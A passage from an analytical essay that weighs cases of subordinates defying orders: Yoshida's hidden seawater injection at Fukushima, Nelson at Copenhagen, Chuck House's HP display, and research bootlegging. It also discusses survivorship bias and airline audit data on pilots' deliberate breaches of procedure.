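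The pumping also stopped for much longer at other times, from 14:53 to 19:04 on 12 March, from 21:45 to 23:50 that night, and from 01:10 to 20:00 on 14 March, when the pit that supplied the seawater ran low. These three gaps add up to 25 hours. TEPCO found no clear link between them and the plant's measurements. The containment pressure rose after the first two stops, but moving fuel or a delayed reaction could also explain that. If stopping for hours had no clear effect on the measurements, stopping for 40 minutes probably had little effect.

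### What the containment pressure suggests

Researchers later used measurements from the plant to investigate whether the water had reached the reactor. In *Water Injection Influence for Accident Progression in Fukushima Dai-ichi Unit 1*, Sakai, Fujii and Nishida (2016) relied on the fact that water falling on molten fuel turns to steam, which should raise the pressure in the containment. They ran a computer model of the accident once with no injection and once with an earlier estimate of the flow, which allowed for losses into other pipes. With no injection, the simulated pressure changed smoothly, as the measured pressure did. With the estimated flow, it jumped when continuous pumping began on 14 March, but the measurements show no such jump. The simulation with the estimated flow could match them only if the leak in the containment had widened at just the right moment, which the researchers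 considered unrealistic.

They concluded that effective injection was probably not achieved until 23 March, when crews moved the hoses to a different inlet. They tried a range of flows from 14 March, and the only one that matched the measured pressure was 0.01 kilograms a second, about a hundredth of what the fire engines could deliver. If water was arriving at the same rate on 12 March, Yoshida's 40 minutes amounted to 24 litres. In their model, injection before 14 March had little influence on the result.

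The model has at least one serious flaw. It predicts that the molten fuel eroded the full thickness of the concrete pedestal under the vessel, but a robot inspection in April 2015 found the pedestal standing, with no great damage in the area inspected. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several explanations, such as that there was less fuel on the floor than they had assumed.

Herranz and Bocanegra (2021), in *Long-term Containment Cooling in Fukushima Unit 1*, reached a similar date with different software. In their simulations, neither the injection recorded in the operators' log nor a run with no injection fit the measured pressure. The best match came when water first arrived about 273 hours after shutdown, around midnight at the start of 23 March. The two studies are not independent, because both teams fitted their models to the same pressure record and noted the same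 change of inlet. But their results agree with what TEPCO itself suspected, and the case for a large flow on 12 March rests mainly on an assumed pump pressure.

Herranz and Bocanegra also varied the successful injection. Moving it 70 hours earlier or later changed the leakage of radioactive caesium from the containment by only a few percentage points. Cutting the flow to a tenth made the leakage several times larger, because the small amount of water reacted with the hot metal and heated it more than it cooled it. This result applies to a reactor that had been leaking for days, and nobody has tested whether it holds for 12 March. If it does, a trickle of seawater might have done some harm.

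Yoshida's disobedience made almost no difference to the meltdown of Unit 1, because the core had melted long before the order. It is also hard to see how a 40-minute pause in the seawater injection could have led to the loss of a third of Japan.

### What the calculation leaves open

The government might have taken longer to decide. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government inquiry's final report, describes how ministers discussing seawater that evening found their official advisers silent or hard to follow, and came to distrust them. An approval that depended on such a meeting could easily have taken hours. That would have mattered little at Unit 1 if the water was going into the condenser. But crews began pumping water into Unit 3 the next morning and Unit 2 the day after, and if headquarters had got used to waiting for the prime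 minister's permission, it might have delayed the water there too. The calculation for Unit 1 does not apply to those reactors' pipes, so a delay might have mattered more.

But Yoshida's secret defiance would not have prevented such a habit from forming, because headquarters thought he had obeyed. According to the inquiry, advice from the Prime Minister's Office also influenced decisions about water at Units 2 and 3.

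His wider leadership may also have mattered far more than the seawater. An article in The Conversation (2018) makes this case using more than 28 hours of testimony that Yoshida gave to the government inquiry. It describes him and his staff improvising in the dark, without working instruments or much outside help. About 70 people stayed at the plant during the worst hours of 15 March. The *Homage* reports that one worker doubted anyone else could have contained the disaster. This is good evidence of how much Yoshida's staff trusted him, but they had no other superintendent to compare him with. The seawater decision can't show how good a leader he was either, because he could have been indispensable even if none of the seawater reached the reactor.

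### Whether he was right to continue

Judging Yoshida's decision by whether the water reached the reactor, which it probably didn't, would be outcome bias. He knew that the reactor needed cooling, that the fresh water had run out, and that his crews had spent hours clearing radioactive debris and laying new hoses after the explosion. TEPCO worked out only later how much of the water might have been escaping. As far as Yoshida could tell, stopping would have left the fuel without its only source of cooling.

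The reasons for stopping were weak by comparison. Headquarters had no evidence that recriticality (a restarted chain reaction) was likely and expected to be able to rule it out. Seawater can help a chain reaction by slowing neutrons, but so can the fresh water that crews had been pumping in since 04:00. The other reason was to avoid offending the prime minister. This mattered because TEPCO would need the government's help for weeks, but a site superintendent could reasonably put cooling first. Continuing to pump was a sound decision given what Yoshida knew.

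A better-informed superintendent would have worried more about the pipes than about the 40 minutes. Closing the side branches or moving the hoses to the other inlet, as crews did on 23 March, might have sent far more water to the fuel than any argument with headquarters could have saved, without anyone disobeying an order.

### The cost of deceiving headquarters

The way he did it is harder to justify. After 19:25, people at headquarters believed that no seawater was going into Unit 1. Part of their job was to analyse the accident and advise the station, and they were now wrong about the most important thing anyone was doing to that reactor. They might have blamed a rise in pressure or radiation on the lack of water, and if the chain reaction had restarted, they would have had good reason to rule out seawater as the cause.

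The deception also removed a safeguard against Yoshida being wrong, because his superiors could not check a decision they didn't know he had made. If at 19:45 a government adviser had found a good technical reason to stop, headquarters would not have repeated the order, since it thought the pumps were already off. Petrov, whatever his instructions were, told the duty officer what he believed, and the officers above him could still check it against other evidence.

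He could have refused openly. According to the *Homage*, he had just done so with Takekuro on the telephone. Refusing again on the video link might have led the president to insist or to replace him, which could have caused a delay of more than 40 minutes. An open refusal might also have worked, because TEPCO later agreed that the decision belonged to the superintendent. Yoshida had little time and no way of knowing how headquarters would react, so the deception is understandable. But it would do more harm if others copied it. Once managers at headquarters know that superintendents sometimes fake compliance, they can no longer rely on a report that a pump is off or a valve is closed, even when lives depend on it.

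The damage seems to have been small in this case. None of these accounts describes a decision that went wrong because headquarters thought the pumps were off. That is partly luck, and Yoshida should not get credit for it any more than he should be blamed for the water not reaching the reactor.

### What the inquiries said

TEPCO did not condemn Yoshida. Its 2012 report says circumstances forced him to decide against the judgement of headquarters, and it blames headquarters for putting an outsider's opinion ahead of that of the person responsible for the emergency. It recommends a clearer chain of command, with headquarters supporting the site rather than interfering. TEPCO was judging itself, and had reason to favour this account. Critics had accused the company of delaying the use of seawater to protect its investment in the reactors, and the story of a superintendent who insisted on pumping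 while politicians hesitated helped to answer them.

The government inquiry gives less weight to the clash. It found that in most cases Yoshida had already reached a similar conclusion by the time advice came from the Prime Minister's Office, so the advice changed little. When the advice conflicted with his view, the site and headquarters tended to follow it. The inquiry also shows that communication between TEPCO and the Prime Minister's Office was poor. TEPCO had never planned to station anyone with the prime minister, and Takekuro at first had to rely on a mobile phone. The people he was advising learned of the explosion at Unit 1 from television. An order based on such poor communication deserved some scepticism, but the confusion also made it more important to pass on accurate information.

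Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of an independent investigation ten years after the accident, notes that many earlier reports criticised TEPCO's employees for obeying superiors without question. But it also quotes the government inquiry's complaint that staff carried out important steps "without seeking direction from senior staff". The two criticisms are compatible if employees are supposed to object openly and keep their superiors informed. Yoshida objected openly to Takekuro but failed to keep headquarters informed.

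### The decisions at TEPCO that produced no hero

Operators at Unit 3 also acted on their own judgement during the crisis, but they are not celebrated as heroes. They shut down an emergency cooling pump without first asking the station's emergency centre. According to TEPCO, the pump was running below its normal speed and no longer getting water into the reactor, and the operators feared that it would break and release steam. They planned to open a relief valve to lower the pressure and then use a diesel fire pump. A panel light suggested that the valve had power, but the valve did not open. The emergency centre as a whole took about an hour to learn what had happened, and the core was later damaged.

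TEPCO defends the operators by arguing that the shift supervisor had the authority to stop the pump and that the hour's delay made no difference. If that is right, they did not deviate from their orders. But TEPCO makes a similar argument about Yoshida's authority, and he became famous for disobedience anyway. The operators also had sensible reasons and incomplete information. The inquiry reports discuss their case as a communication problem.

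The decision that might have mattered most came three years before the accident, and everyone involved followed procedure. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, which stood 10 metres above sea level. The company's civil engineers wanted to start on countermeasures. According to Okuyama, Yoshida, who then headed the department above them, did not favour building for a wave of that height. His superior, Sakae Muto, referred the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and left the existing design assumptions in place. The engineers' group manager saw this as buying time. The *Homage* cites the same episode as evidence that Yoshida did more than anyone in the industry to gather data on tsunamis.

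Makoto Takao, who led the engineers' work on tsunamis, later testified that he "lost heart" when he heard the decision. In 2009 his group proposed a team from several sections of the department to work on countermeasures, and management rejected that too. None of the engineers is known to have gone over their managers' heads. It is unclear whether an engineer who did so could have got a wall built, or the backup generators moved, by March 2011. But doing so would have been an attempt to prevent the meltdowns, whereas Yoshida ignored his order when the fuel in Unit 1 had already been uncovered for a day.

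## Disobedience rewarded because it succeeded: Copenhagen and Hewlett-Packard

After Fukushima, Yoshida's company concluded that he had been right to ignore its order. Some institutions go further and honour a subordinate for ignoring a superior. An honour helps a story survive because it comes with a citation, a ceremony and sometimes a photograph, but institutions rarely give one until they know that the disobedience succeeded. Horatio Nelson ignored an admiral's signal to break off a battle in 1801 and became a viscount. Chuck House, an engineer at the American electronics company Hewlett-Packard (HP), kept working on a product that the company's co-founder wanted dropped, and later received a "Medal of Defiance".

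### The signal and the telescope

In 1801 Britain was at war with France and was stopping neutral ships from trading with it. History of War's *Battle of Copenhagen, 2 April 1801* explains that most neutral countries believed their flags should protect their ships. Russia, Denmark, Sweden and Prussia had formed a league to defend that principle. Britain sent a fleet to the Baltic under Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, with Nelson as second in command. On 2 April Nelson attacked the Danish ships and batteries at Copenhagen through a narrow channel, while Parker waited several miles to the north with the heavier ships. Three of Nelson's twelve ships of the line, the largest type of warship, ran aground. The Danes were still firing after about three hours, and Parker signalled every ship to discontinue the action.

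Nelson acknowledged the signal but did not pass it on. He kept flying signal No. 16, the order to engage the enemy more closely. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, he used No. 16 in all three battles where he held chief command. The Danish fire weakened over the next hour, and Nelson then negotiated an armistice.

In the famous version, Nelson tells his flag captain, Thomas Foley, that a man with one eye has a right to be blind sometimes. He then puts his telescope to the blind eye and says, "I really do not see the signal." According to a review in Standpoint, Nelson's biographer John Sugden went back to the earliest sources for this scene. Three men who stood near Nelson that day, including Lieutenant-Colonel William Stewart, gave accounts that did not mention the blind eye. An unknown fourth informant described it to Lady Malmesbury. Stewart later included the scene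 in a longer narrative, which two of Nelson's biographers published in 1809, after Nelson's death. He may have remembered more by then, or added a good story that was already going round. Several recent writers call the scene an invention, but Sugden thinks that goes much too far.

The telescope story matters little to the question of disobedience, because Nelson had acknowledged the signal and knew what it said. If he made the gesture, it was a joke in front of officers who had just seen him discuss the order.

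### Whether Parker left Nelson a choice

It is less certain that the order bound him. The Naval Historical Society of Australia calls the signal "permissive", and Gifford, in a blog post on the battle, writes that Parker explicitly hoped Nelson would ignore it if he could. The best-known source for that hope is Robert Southey's 1813 biography, in which Parker reasons that Nelson will ignore the signal if he can keep fighting, and will have an excuse to retreat if he can't. Southey was not there, and a later biography on Project Gutenberg calls his pictures of Nelson's life "stirring but often inaccurate". Parker's chaplain, Alexander Scott, was aboard Parker's flagship and recalled that the two admirals had agreed in advance that such a signal would leave the choice to Nelson. But Scott later became Nelson's chaplain and friend, and his recollections came out four decades after the battle.

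The form of the signal is evidence against this reading. Parker addressed it to the whole fleet, though he could have directed it to Nelson's ship alone, and the other captains had no way of knowing that it was optional. Nelson is also supposed to have said afterwards that he had fought contrary to orders and might hang for it. That would be an odd thing to say if he and Parker had agreed that the signal was optional, unless he was joking again.

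The behaviour of Nelson's second in command, Rear-Admiral Thomas Graves, suggests that officers in the battle took the signal for a real order. Graves repeated it, as his duty required, but hoisted it where few ships could see it and left Nelson's No. 16 flying where more could. If Scott was right, Nelson used discretion that Parker had given him, and Graves, whom hardly anyone remembers, took a bigger risk with his career than Nelson did.

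### The captain who obeyed

Captain Edward Riou of the frigate Amazon led a group of frigates and smaller ships at the northern end of the line. The groundings had left too few large ships to attack the Trekroner, a powerful fort guarding the harbour, so Riou engaged it with ships that were far too light. He saw Parker's signal and obeyed it, reportedly asking what Nelson would think of them. As the Amazon turned her stern to the fort to withdraw, a Danish shot killed him.

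Riou's death after obeying the signal does not prove that obedience was the mistake, though it can seem to when his story is told beside Nelson's. His ships were losing to the fort, the withdrawal got the rest of them away, and he might equally have died by staying. Nelson was also standing on an open deck under fire. If a shot had killed him just after he ignored the signal, historians might now describe an admiral who threw away his life, and perhaps his ships, by defying a cautious superior.

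There is better evidence about what would have happened in a general retreat. The wind was blowing from the south, so Nelson's ships could not go back the way they had come and would have had to sail north between the shoals and past the Trekroner fort. Gifford notes that this would have exposed them to fire from a section of the Danish defences that was still active. Nelson's ships made the same passage later that day, after a truce had silenced the guns. Two of them, including his flagship, the Elephant, ran aground within range of the fort and stayed there for hours. With the fort still firing, the fleet could easily have lost both ships, and damaged ships retreating in haste would probably have steered worse than they did under a truce.

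Nelson would probably have lost some ships and men even if he had obeyed Parker's signal. He also knew more about the situation than Parker, who was several miles away and could see that ships were in trouble but not how hard it would be to get them out.

The case for the battle itself is weaker. Times Higher Education's *Why Nelson should have deployed his good eye* (2001) calls it a "tragic error" of intelligence. Tsar Paul of Russia, who held the league together, had been assassinated in March, but the news had not reached the British fleet. His death might have ended the league without an attack on Copenhagen. Nelson didn't know about it, so it is no reason to criticise his decision. But it affects how much credit he deserves for the peace, since ignoring the signal may have saved several ships in a battle that Britain did not need to fight.

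Nelson had also left the line of battle without orders at Cape St Vincent in 1797. He helped capture two Spanish ships and received a knighthood. In 1799 he refused Lord Keith's order to send ships to protect Minorca, because he thought Naples mattered more. Nobody attacked Minorca, so his refusal did no harm there, but the Admiralty reprimanded him. Although Nelson is one of the most closely studied officers in history, this refusal is known mostly to specialists, while every popular biography includes the rewarded deviations at Cape St Vincent and Copenhagen.

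### Austria's medal for initiative

Many people believe that Austria once had a medal for successful disobedience. Empress Maria Theresa founded the Military Order of Maria Theresa in 1757, during the Seven Years' War, and officers from every branch of the army could receive it. According to Graus's *Charter of the Habsburg Military Order of Maria Theresa from 1757* (2019), the order existed until 1931 and only an officer's merits counted.

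According to the Theresian Military Academy's *Military Order of Maria Theresa*, an act qualified for the medal if it was successful, had an essential impact on a campaign, and was something the officer did on his own initiative that "might have been omitted by an honorable officer without reproach". Merely carrying out an order didn't qualify, because failing to carry it out would have brought reproach. But the officer didn't have to break an order either. The Tallinn Museum of Orders of Knighthood's *The Military Order of Maria Theresa* calls it a popular myth that the medal was for acting against an explicit command, and traces the myth to the wording about initiative.

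The myth is partly true. An officer can always omit a forbidden act without reproach, so forbidden acts pass that part of the test. According to The World of the Habsburgs' *Pension provision appropriate to station*, disobedience could in an extreme case lead to the award, provided that it succeeded. In most of the acts that qualified, though, the officer probably took an opportunity that his orders neither required nor forbade.

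Because the medal requires success, the list of recipients is useless for judging whether initiative is worthwhile. Suppose 100 officers attack without orders. Whether 10 or 90 of them win, every attack on the list is a success, so we can't use the list to estimate the success rate among all attacks. In the recording-rate formula, a medal like this sets the rate for harmful and fruitless deviations to zero.

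### The monitor that Packard wanted gone

HP began as a maker of electronic test instruments. In 1966 House was working in its oscilloscope division in Colorado Springs when he took on a request from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a screen that air traffic controllers could use to track planes. A colleague's new design shortened the picture tube from 54 inches to 18 but blurred the letters that identified each plane, so the prototype failed to meet the FAA's main requirement.

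*The Inside Story of the HP 1300A X-Y Display* (House, 2011) gives the fullest account. House liked the prototype too much to give it up. Over the Christmas holidays he took it on a family trip to California, with the front passenger seat removed from his Volkswagen to make room for the crate, and showed it to about 20 potential customers in two weeks. Engineers, doctors and astronomers were enthusiastic. The division's marketing manager, Bill Terry, still estimated world demand at 31 displays.

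David Packard, HP's co-founder, reviewed the division's work in February and told its executives that when he came back the following year, "I don't want to see this project in the lab." House was absent and heard about it the next day. He protested that Terry's forecast was at least 6% too low because it omitted the two displays his father wanted. By the time Packard returned a year later, HP had already sold 40. When he saw the display, he pounded the table and shouted that he thought he had told them to kill it. House replied that Packard had asked not to see it in the lab, and that it was now in production.

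House's own managers knew what he was doing. Dar Howard, his boss's boss, heard his arguments and let him continue for about nine months, at an extra cost of roughly $60,000. House's reply to Packard exploited a loophole in the wording, and Packard had plainly meant to end the project, but it was Howard who decided to go against Packard's wishes. House calls that decision courageous, though Howard does not seem to have received a medal for it.

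The decision was also reasonable without hindsight. The displays sold for about $2,000 each, so even the 31 sales Terry forecast would have brought in about $62,000, roughly the extra development cost. HP would still have lost money, since it also had to build the displays, but the loss would have been minor for the company. And the forecast might have been far too low, because the displays were a completely new kind of product.

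That estimate was too low by a factor of more than 500. HP eventually sold 17,000 units of the three large-screen models that House's team designed, for $35 million. These are House's figures, and the $35 million is revenue, not profit. Early buyers included the computing pioneers Alan Kay and Douglas Engelbart. House also says the display played a part in the television pictures of the first moon landing and in a pioneering heart operation. He wrote in 2011 that the surgeon was DeBakey, but named Denton Cooley in Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Chuck House* (2018). The sales are a firmer measure of the project's achievement than these uses, because another company might have supplied a display for any one of them.

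### How the medal came about

HP did not reward House at the time. He told the division in a speech that companies first ignore a new idea, then try to stop it, then water it down, and finally take the credit. In response, Howard removed him as manager of the display programme. House estimates that the aftermath of the project set his career back five years.

House received the medal on 1 April 1982 as one of several gag gifts at his farewell party, when he was leaving Colorado Springs to become HP's corporate engineering director. IT History Society's *Charles (Chuck) H. House* quotes the citation as commending "extraordinary contempt and defiance beyond the normal call of engineering duty". House thought it was a joke and threw the certificate away some months later. He did not learn until twenty years later that Packard had approved it.

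Packard gave a grander account in his autobiography, *The HP Way*, where he wrote that he presented the medal to House himself at a gathering of HP engineers. According to House, Packard said there that the honour was for insubordination "when the guy is right". A company can apply that test only after the sales figures are in. It cannot help an engineer decide whether to continue a cancelled project, and an engineer whose equally sensible project found only 31 buyers could not use it as a defence.

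The story became famous through a series of accidents. Gifford Pinchot III was looking for people who behaved like entrepreneurs inside large companies, and an executive at Tektronix, HP's main rival in oscilloscopes, advised him to see House. Pinchot noticed the certificate by House's bookcase when he bent down to pick up his briefcase, and he took a Polaroid photograph that is now the only record of it. House's story became the first chapter of Pinchot's book *Intrapreneuring* (1985). HP's public relations department objected to the manuscript, but Packard read a paragraph, laughed and told them to print it. The department then turned down requests from Time, The New York Times and the Today show. HP's managers reversed that decision in January 1985 because they were irritated that several business publications were skipping HP's annual press conference to attend one at Apple.

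Pinchot left out the five lost years. If House had quit during that time, there would have been no farewell party and no certificate for Pinchot to notice. The display would have sold just as well, but hardly anyone would know that an engineer had defied Packard to make it. The story was also useful to Packard by the 1980s, because, as House later found out, Packard was worried that creativity was declining at HP and wanted to set an example that it was acceptable to challenge people.

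Stopping a project also helped House's career, though this is less well known. A few years after the display, he led an attempt to match a new Tektronix oscilloscope. He started two years late, with $2 million against the $7 million Tektronix had already spent. He told the Computer History Museum that he recommended cancelling the project with Packard in the room, and in the same meeting suggested a tool for examining digital circuits. That tool became HP's logic analyser line, which he regards as the high point of his work there. If he had hidden the oscilloscope from Packard and kept going, the persistence that made him famous might have cost HP far more than $60,000.

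### What happens to hidden research

Researchers who study innovation call work like House's "bootlegging", meaning research that employees do for the company's benefit without official approval, usually out of sight of senior management. Their immediate bosses sometimes know about it, as House's did. Several studies have looked at bootleggers in general rather than one hero, which should make it possible to find out how such projects usually end.

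Augsdörfer's *Path dependency in unplanned R&D* (2004) reports 123 interviews at 57 companies in England, France and Germany. In one case, which resembles House's, a senior researcher at the drug company Beecham proposed a new filtering method for extracting a compound, and his manager said no. He and his team worked on it in secret for a year, and the company eventually invested tens of millions of pounds in a plant that used it.

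Most bootlegging is much more modest. Augsdörfer estimates that 5–10% of researchers do it, for 5–10% of their working hours, which comes to less than 1% of a laboratory's total labour. He gives a breakdown for one engineering company:

| Purpose of the hidden work | Share |
|---|---|
| Small tests of ideas before proposing them | 40% |
| Improving existing products or processes | 34% |
| Fixing urgent problems for colleagues | 20% |
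| New products or processes | 5% |
| Pure science | 1% |

House's display belongs to the 5%. Most of the examples of bootlegging that companies gave Augsdörfer were new products, but his interviews with researchers showed that such projects were rare. Comparing the companies' examples with the interviews shows how events are selected to become stories, which is seldom possible with military cases. The companies picked examples that made good stories, and Augsdörfer warns that they had reasons to choose successes and to build on the "heroism and fascination" of bootlegging.

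The same selection affects his figures on how projects ended. When researchers revealed their hidden work, management accepted it in 26 cases, accepted part of it in 2 and dropped it in 3. A few other projects had only scientific value or were still waiting for a use or a decision. Of the ten companies that compared the technical success of bootleg projects with that of normal ones, seven said it was lower, two said it was higher and one said it was the same. Management can accept most of the projects it sees even if bootleg projects succeed less often, because researchers tend to reveal a hidden project only after it has started to work.

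*Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014), the largest survey of bootlegging, includes an interview with a technologist who tries to make a side project official if it looks promising and, if it doesn't, says "I'll play with something else". The technologist can drop such a project without a manager rejecting it or anyone recording that it existed.

Criscuolo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying people instead of projects. They warn that looking only at bootleg projects can cause serious selection bias. In 2010 they surveyed all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the technical career ladder of one multinational company, which they call Neptune. They received 408 replies, of which 238 were complete enough to analyse. Neptune gave its researchers no free time for their own ideas and audited how they spent their hours. Each year a committee of managers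 rated everyone on their work's contribution to the business, and 24% of the sample had the top rating.

The respondents had spent an average of 14% of their time on unofficial projects in 2007. Someone who had spent 23%, one standard deviation more, was 17% more likely to get the top rating three years later. The researchers allowed for earlier ratings, seniority, motivation and other individual differences. They also looked for signs that good ratings led people to bootleg more, as might happen if managers gave successful engineers more freedom, and found none.

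Engineers gained nothing from bootlegging if their unit performed poorly or their colleagues seldom bootlegged. When Neptune tightened its rules for early-stage projects partway through the period, people who increased their bootlegging were slightly less likely to get the top rating. The drop was about an eighth as large as the benefit of earlier bootlegging in the same model. With other factors held constant, engineers whose colleagues bootlegged more were also less likely to get the top rating, which complicates the case that bootlegging helped the company as a whole.

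An engineer whose hidden projects all failed could still be in this sample with a low rating, so abandoned projects count indirectly. But the survey covered only people who had already risen through the technical ranks by contributing significantly to Neptune's products, and they had been at the company for almost 20 years on average. Bootleggers who lost a job or missed a promotion because their projects failed were not among the 600. The survey also used mild wording to encourage honest answers. One item asked whether people had the flexibility to work around their official plan, which may measure the freedom their managers gave them as much as their willingness to defy a rule.

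Other research has similar gaps. Masoudnia (2012) points out that most studies of bootlegging cover only one or a few cases, and that most authors view it favourably despite lacking solid evidence and disagreeing about its outcomes. Szwejczewski and Masoudnia (2022) report interviews only with serial bootleggers, which leaves out anyone who tried it once, failed and stopped. *The nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) questions the standard explanation, that employees break rules to reach company goals nobody has funded, and distinguishes missionary, user and exploratory forms. The distinction is a useful warning against treating all hidden work as the same kind of act, but it concerns the work's purpose rather than its failure rate. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest comparing bootleg projects with official ones from beginning to end, which would come closest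 to supplying a base rate.

### Why risky habits look good among survivors

Jerker Denrell argued in 2003 that a practice that makes results more extreme can look valuable even if it is worthless and nobody exaggerates. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the idea came to him in a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that others doubted. Denrell realised that people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

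Suppose 100 companies follow each of three policies, and any company earning less than 5 goes out of business. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Results | Average of all 100 | Survivors | Average of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 earn 9, 50 earn 11 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Bold | 50 earn 0, 50 earn 20 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Reckless | 80 earn 0, 20 earn 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Bold companies earn no more on average than cautious ones, but a researcher who visits only the survivors will find that the bold ones earn twice as much. The reckless policy is much worse than caution, yet its survivors look just as good as the bold ones. The effect also appears when results are less extreme. If earnings follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, nearly every company survives and the survivors average 10.0. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation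 is 10, 69% survive and they average 15.1.

Denrell adds that people would get this wrong even with full information about the failures, because they call the same behaviour visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

The Neptune survey could have a related problem even if nobody had left the company. It measured success by whether someone got the top rating, which about a quarter of people did. If ordinary engineers' performance follows a bell curve and 24% of them get the top rating, then 29% of a group with the same average and a 30% wider spread will get it. That is an increase of about a fifth, close to the size of the effect that Criscuolo and colleagues found. More of the second group would also do very badly, but a rating with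 only two bands puts a very bad year in the same band as an ordinary one. The published result is therefore compatible with bootlegging having no benefit for average performance at Neptune, though this calculation doesn't show that it has none.

A wider spread does raise the average in some situations. If a company can drop a bad project early, it loses a little on each failure and keeps all of the gain from a rare success. HP risked about $60,000 on a display that brought in $35 million, so it could have afforded many similar projects that failed. The bootlegging Augsdörfer describes is similarly cheap. Nelson could not limit his losses this way, because a fleet that stays under fire too long cannot recover its lost ships and men by withdrawing later.

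## Airline crews who depart from procedure

Studies of hidden research tend to miss projects that failed quietly. Some airlines get a better count of deviations by putting a trained observer in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observer records every departure from procedure they notice, whether or not it matters, so the logs include many deviations that nobody would tell a story about.

### What the observers record

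The method, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), began when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its three-day course in crew teamwork had changed how pilots behaved at work. According to the FAA, the airline partnered with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin in 1994 to find out. Observers rode in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on 480 routine flights.

*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) defines the audit method by ten characteristics. Crews agree to the observer's presence, management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together, the records are anonymous, and the airline does not punish anyone for what they contain. The observer logs threats, such as a thunderstorm or a complicated radio instruction, and the crew's errors, with a separate category for deliberate breaches of procedure.

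The largest published figures come from an October 2013 talk by James Klinect, head of the company that runs the audits. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that his archive then covered more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines, going back to 1996. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) gives newer figures from Air Mobility Command, the US Air Force's transport arm.

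| | Airlines, 1996–2013 | Air Mobility Command, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights observed | More than 20,000 | 700 |
| Flights with at least one deliberate breach | 49% | 40% |
| Mismanaged breaches | About 20% of breaches | On 10% of flights |

The figures in the last row use different definitions of "mismanaged". Klinect counts a breach as mismanaged if it had a bad outcome, such as a further error, however the crew responded. Cord and Powell count it as mismanaged if the crew failed to notice or correct it, and add that such breaches rarely put the aircraft in an unsafe state. Both sources suggest that most deliberate breaches have no bad outcome.

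Most of these departures are also small. Crews skip altitude callouts, run checklists from memory, or start their taxiing tasks while still on the runway. A more serious entry describes a Boeing 777 coming in to land. A controller had told the crew to hold 160 knots, but the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to ignore the instruction so that the plane would be stable by 1,500 feet. The crew set 126 knots. The first officer offered to fly at 160, but the captain insisted on the slower speed and never told the controller. The captain was breaking one rule to keep another, but controllers use assigned speeds to keep planes apart, and this one had no warning that the plane would slow down. Yoshida's superiors were similarly uninformed when they thought the seawater had stopped. The first officer, the only subordinate in the cockpit, did as the captain said.

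### Deliberate breaches and honest mistakes

Crews who broke rules on purpose also made more mistakes by accident. In Klinect's archive, flights averaged 2.1 unintentional errors with no deliberate breach, 3.9 with one, and 7.5 with two or more. Harder flights don't seem to explain the difference, because all three groups faced about the same number of threats.

The breaches may cause some of the errors. For example, a pilot who runs a checklist from memory may forget a switch they would have caught by reading the list. Or careless crews may simply commit more breaches and make more errors, in which case making them read the checklist would help less than the averages suggest.

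Part of the link between deliberate breaches and other errors may come from how observers decide that a breach is deliberate. When they can't tell what a crew intended, they log a single deliberate breach if the crew makes the same error four or five times in one phase of a flight, such as missing a required call. A forgetful crew can therefore be recorded as defiant, and forgetful crews make other errors too. Klinect concedes that the method isn't perfect. In other cases the intent is clear, because crews discuss their plan to break procedure in front of the observer.

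These averages could hide a few experts who depart from procedure for excellent reasons. But they don't support the idea that people who break rules generally have better judgment than people who follow them.

### One million approaches

The rule about unstable approaches is a good one to trace from breach to accident because it is important and crews often break it. Airlines generally require a crew whose approach is unstable below a set height to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. An approach is stable if the plane is on the right path, at about the right speed, and not sinking too fast. LOSA observers allow a speed between 5 knots below the target and 10 above, and a descent of no more than 1,000 feet a minute. They apply this test over the last 1,000 feet when the crew is flying on instruments and the last 500 feet in clear weather.

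Few airline crews depart from procedure. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, cites figures from around 2011 that put unstable approaches at 3.5–4% of the total. Between 95% and 97% of those crews landed instead of going around. Klinect's 2013 figures are almost the same, with 4% of approaches unstable and 3% of those abandoned. The sources overlap, since the report cites Klinect among others, and Klinect's percentages imply only about 24 go-arounds in 20,000 flights. But airlines that track compliance gave the Foundation similar numbers in private, apart from a couple that reported nearly 100% compliance. ALG JSAIT, an American team that combined several sources of flight and weather data, found that 97% of approaches in US airspace were stable.

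Klinect's percentages give the following picture for a million approaches.

| What happens | Number |
|---|---|
| The approach is stable | 960,000 |
| It is unstable, and the crew goes around | 1,200 |
| It is unstable, and the crew continues to an uneventful landing | 34,800 |
| It is unstable, and the crew lands long, short or well off the centreline | 4,000 |

So about 38,800 crews continue when the rule requires them to go around. These sources do not include the number who have an accident, but a rough estimate can start from the worldwide accident rate in the mid-2010s, about two per million flights. A third of all accidents between 1994 and 2010 were runway excursions, in which a plane runs off the side or end of the runway. ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a set of slides on the Foundation's study, shows that 48% of excursions follow an unstable approach.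 Multiplying these figures gives 2 × 0.33 × 0.48, or about 0.3 excursions following an unstable approach per million approaches.

On this estimate, about one breach in 120,000 ends with the plane off the runway. Approach and landing accidents of every kind make up about 65% of all accidents. Even if all of them followed a breach of this rule, only one breach in 30,000 would lead to an accident.

Accident files, which leave out the safe landings, give a very different impression. The Foundation reviewed 16 years of excursions and concluded that going around could have prevented 83% of them. Both impressions can be accurate, because the decision to continue can precede a large share of accidents even if it almost never leads to one.

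### Whether the rule is worth following

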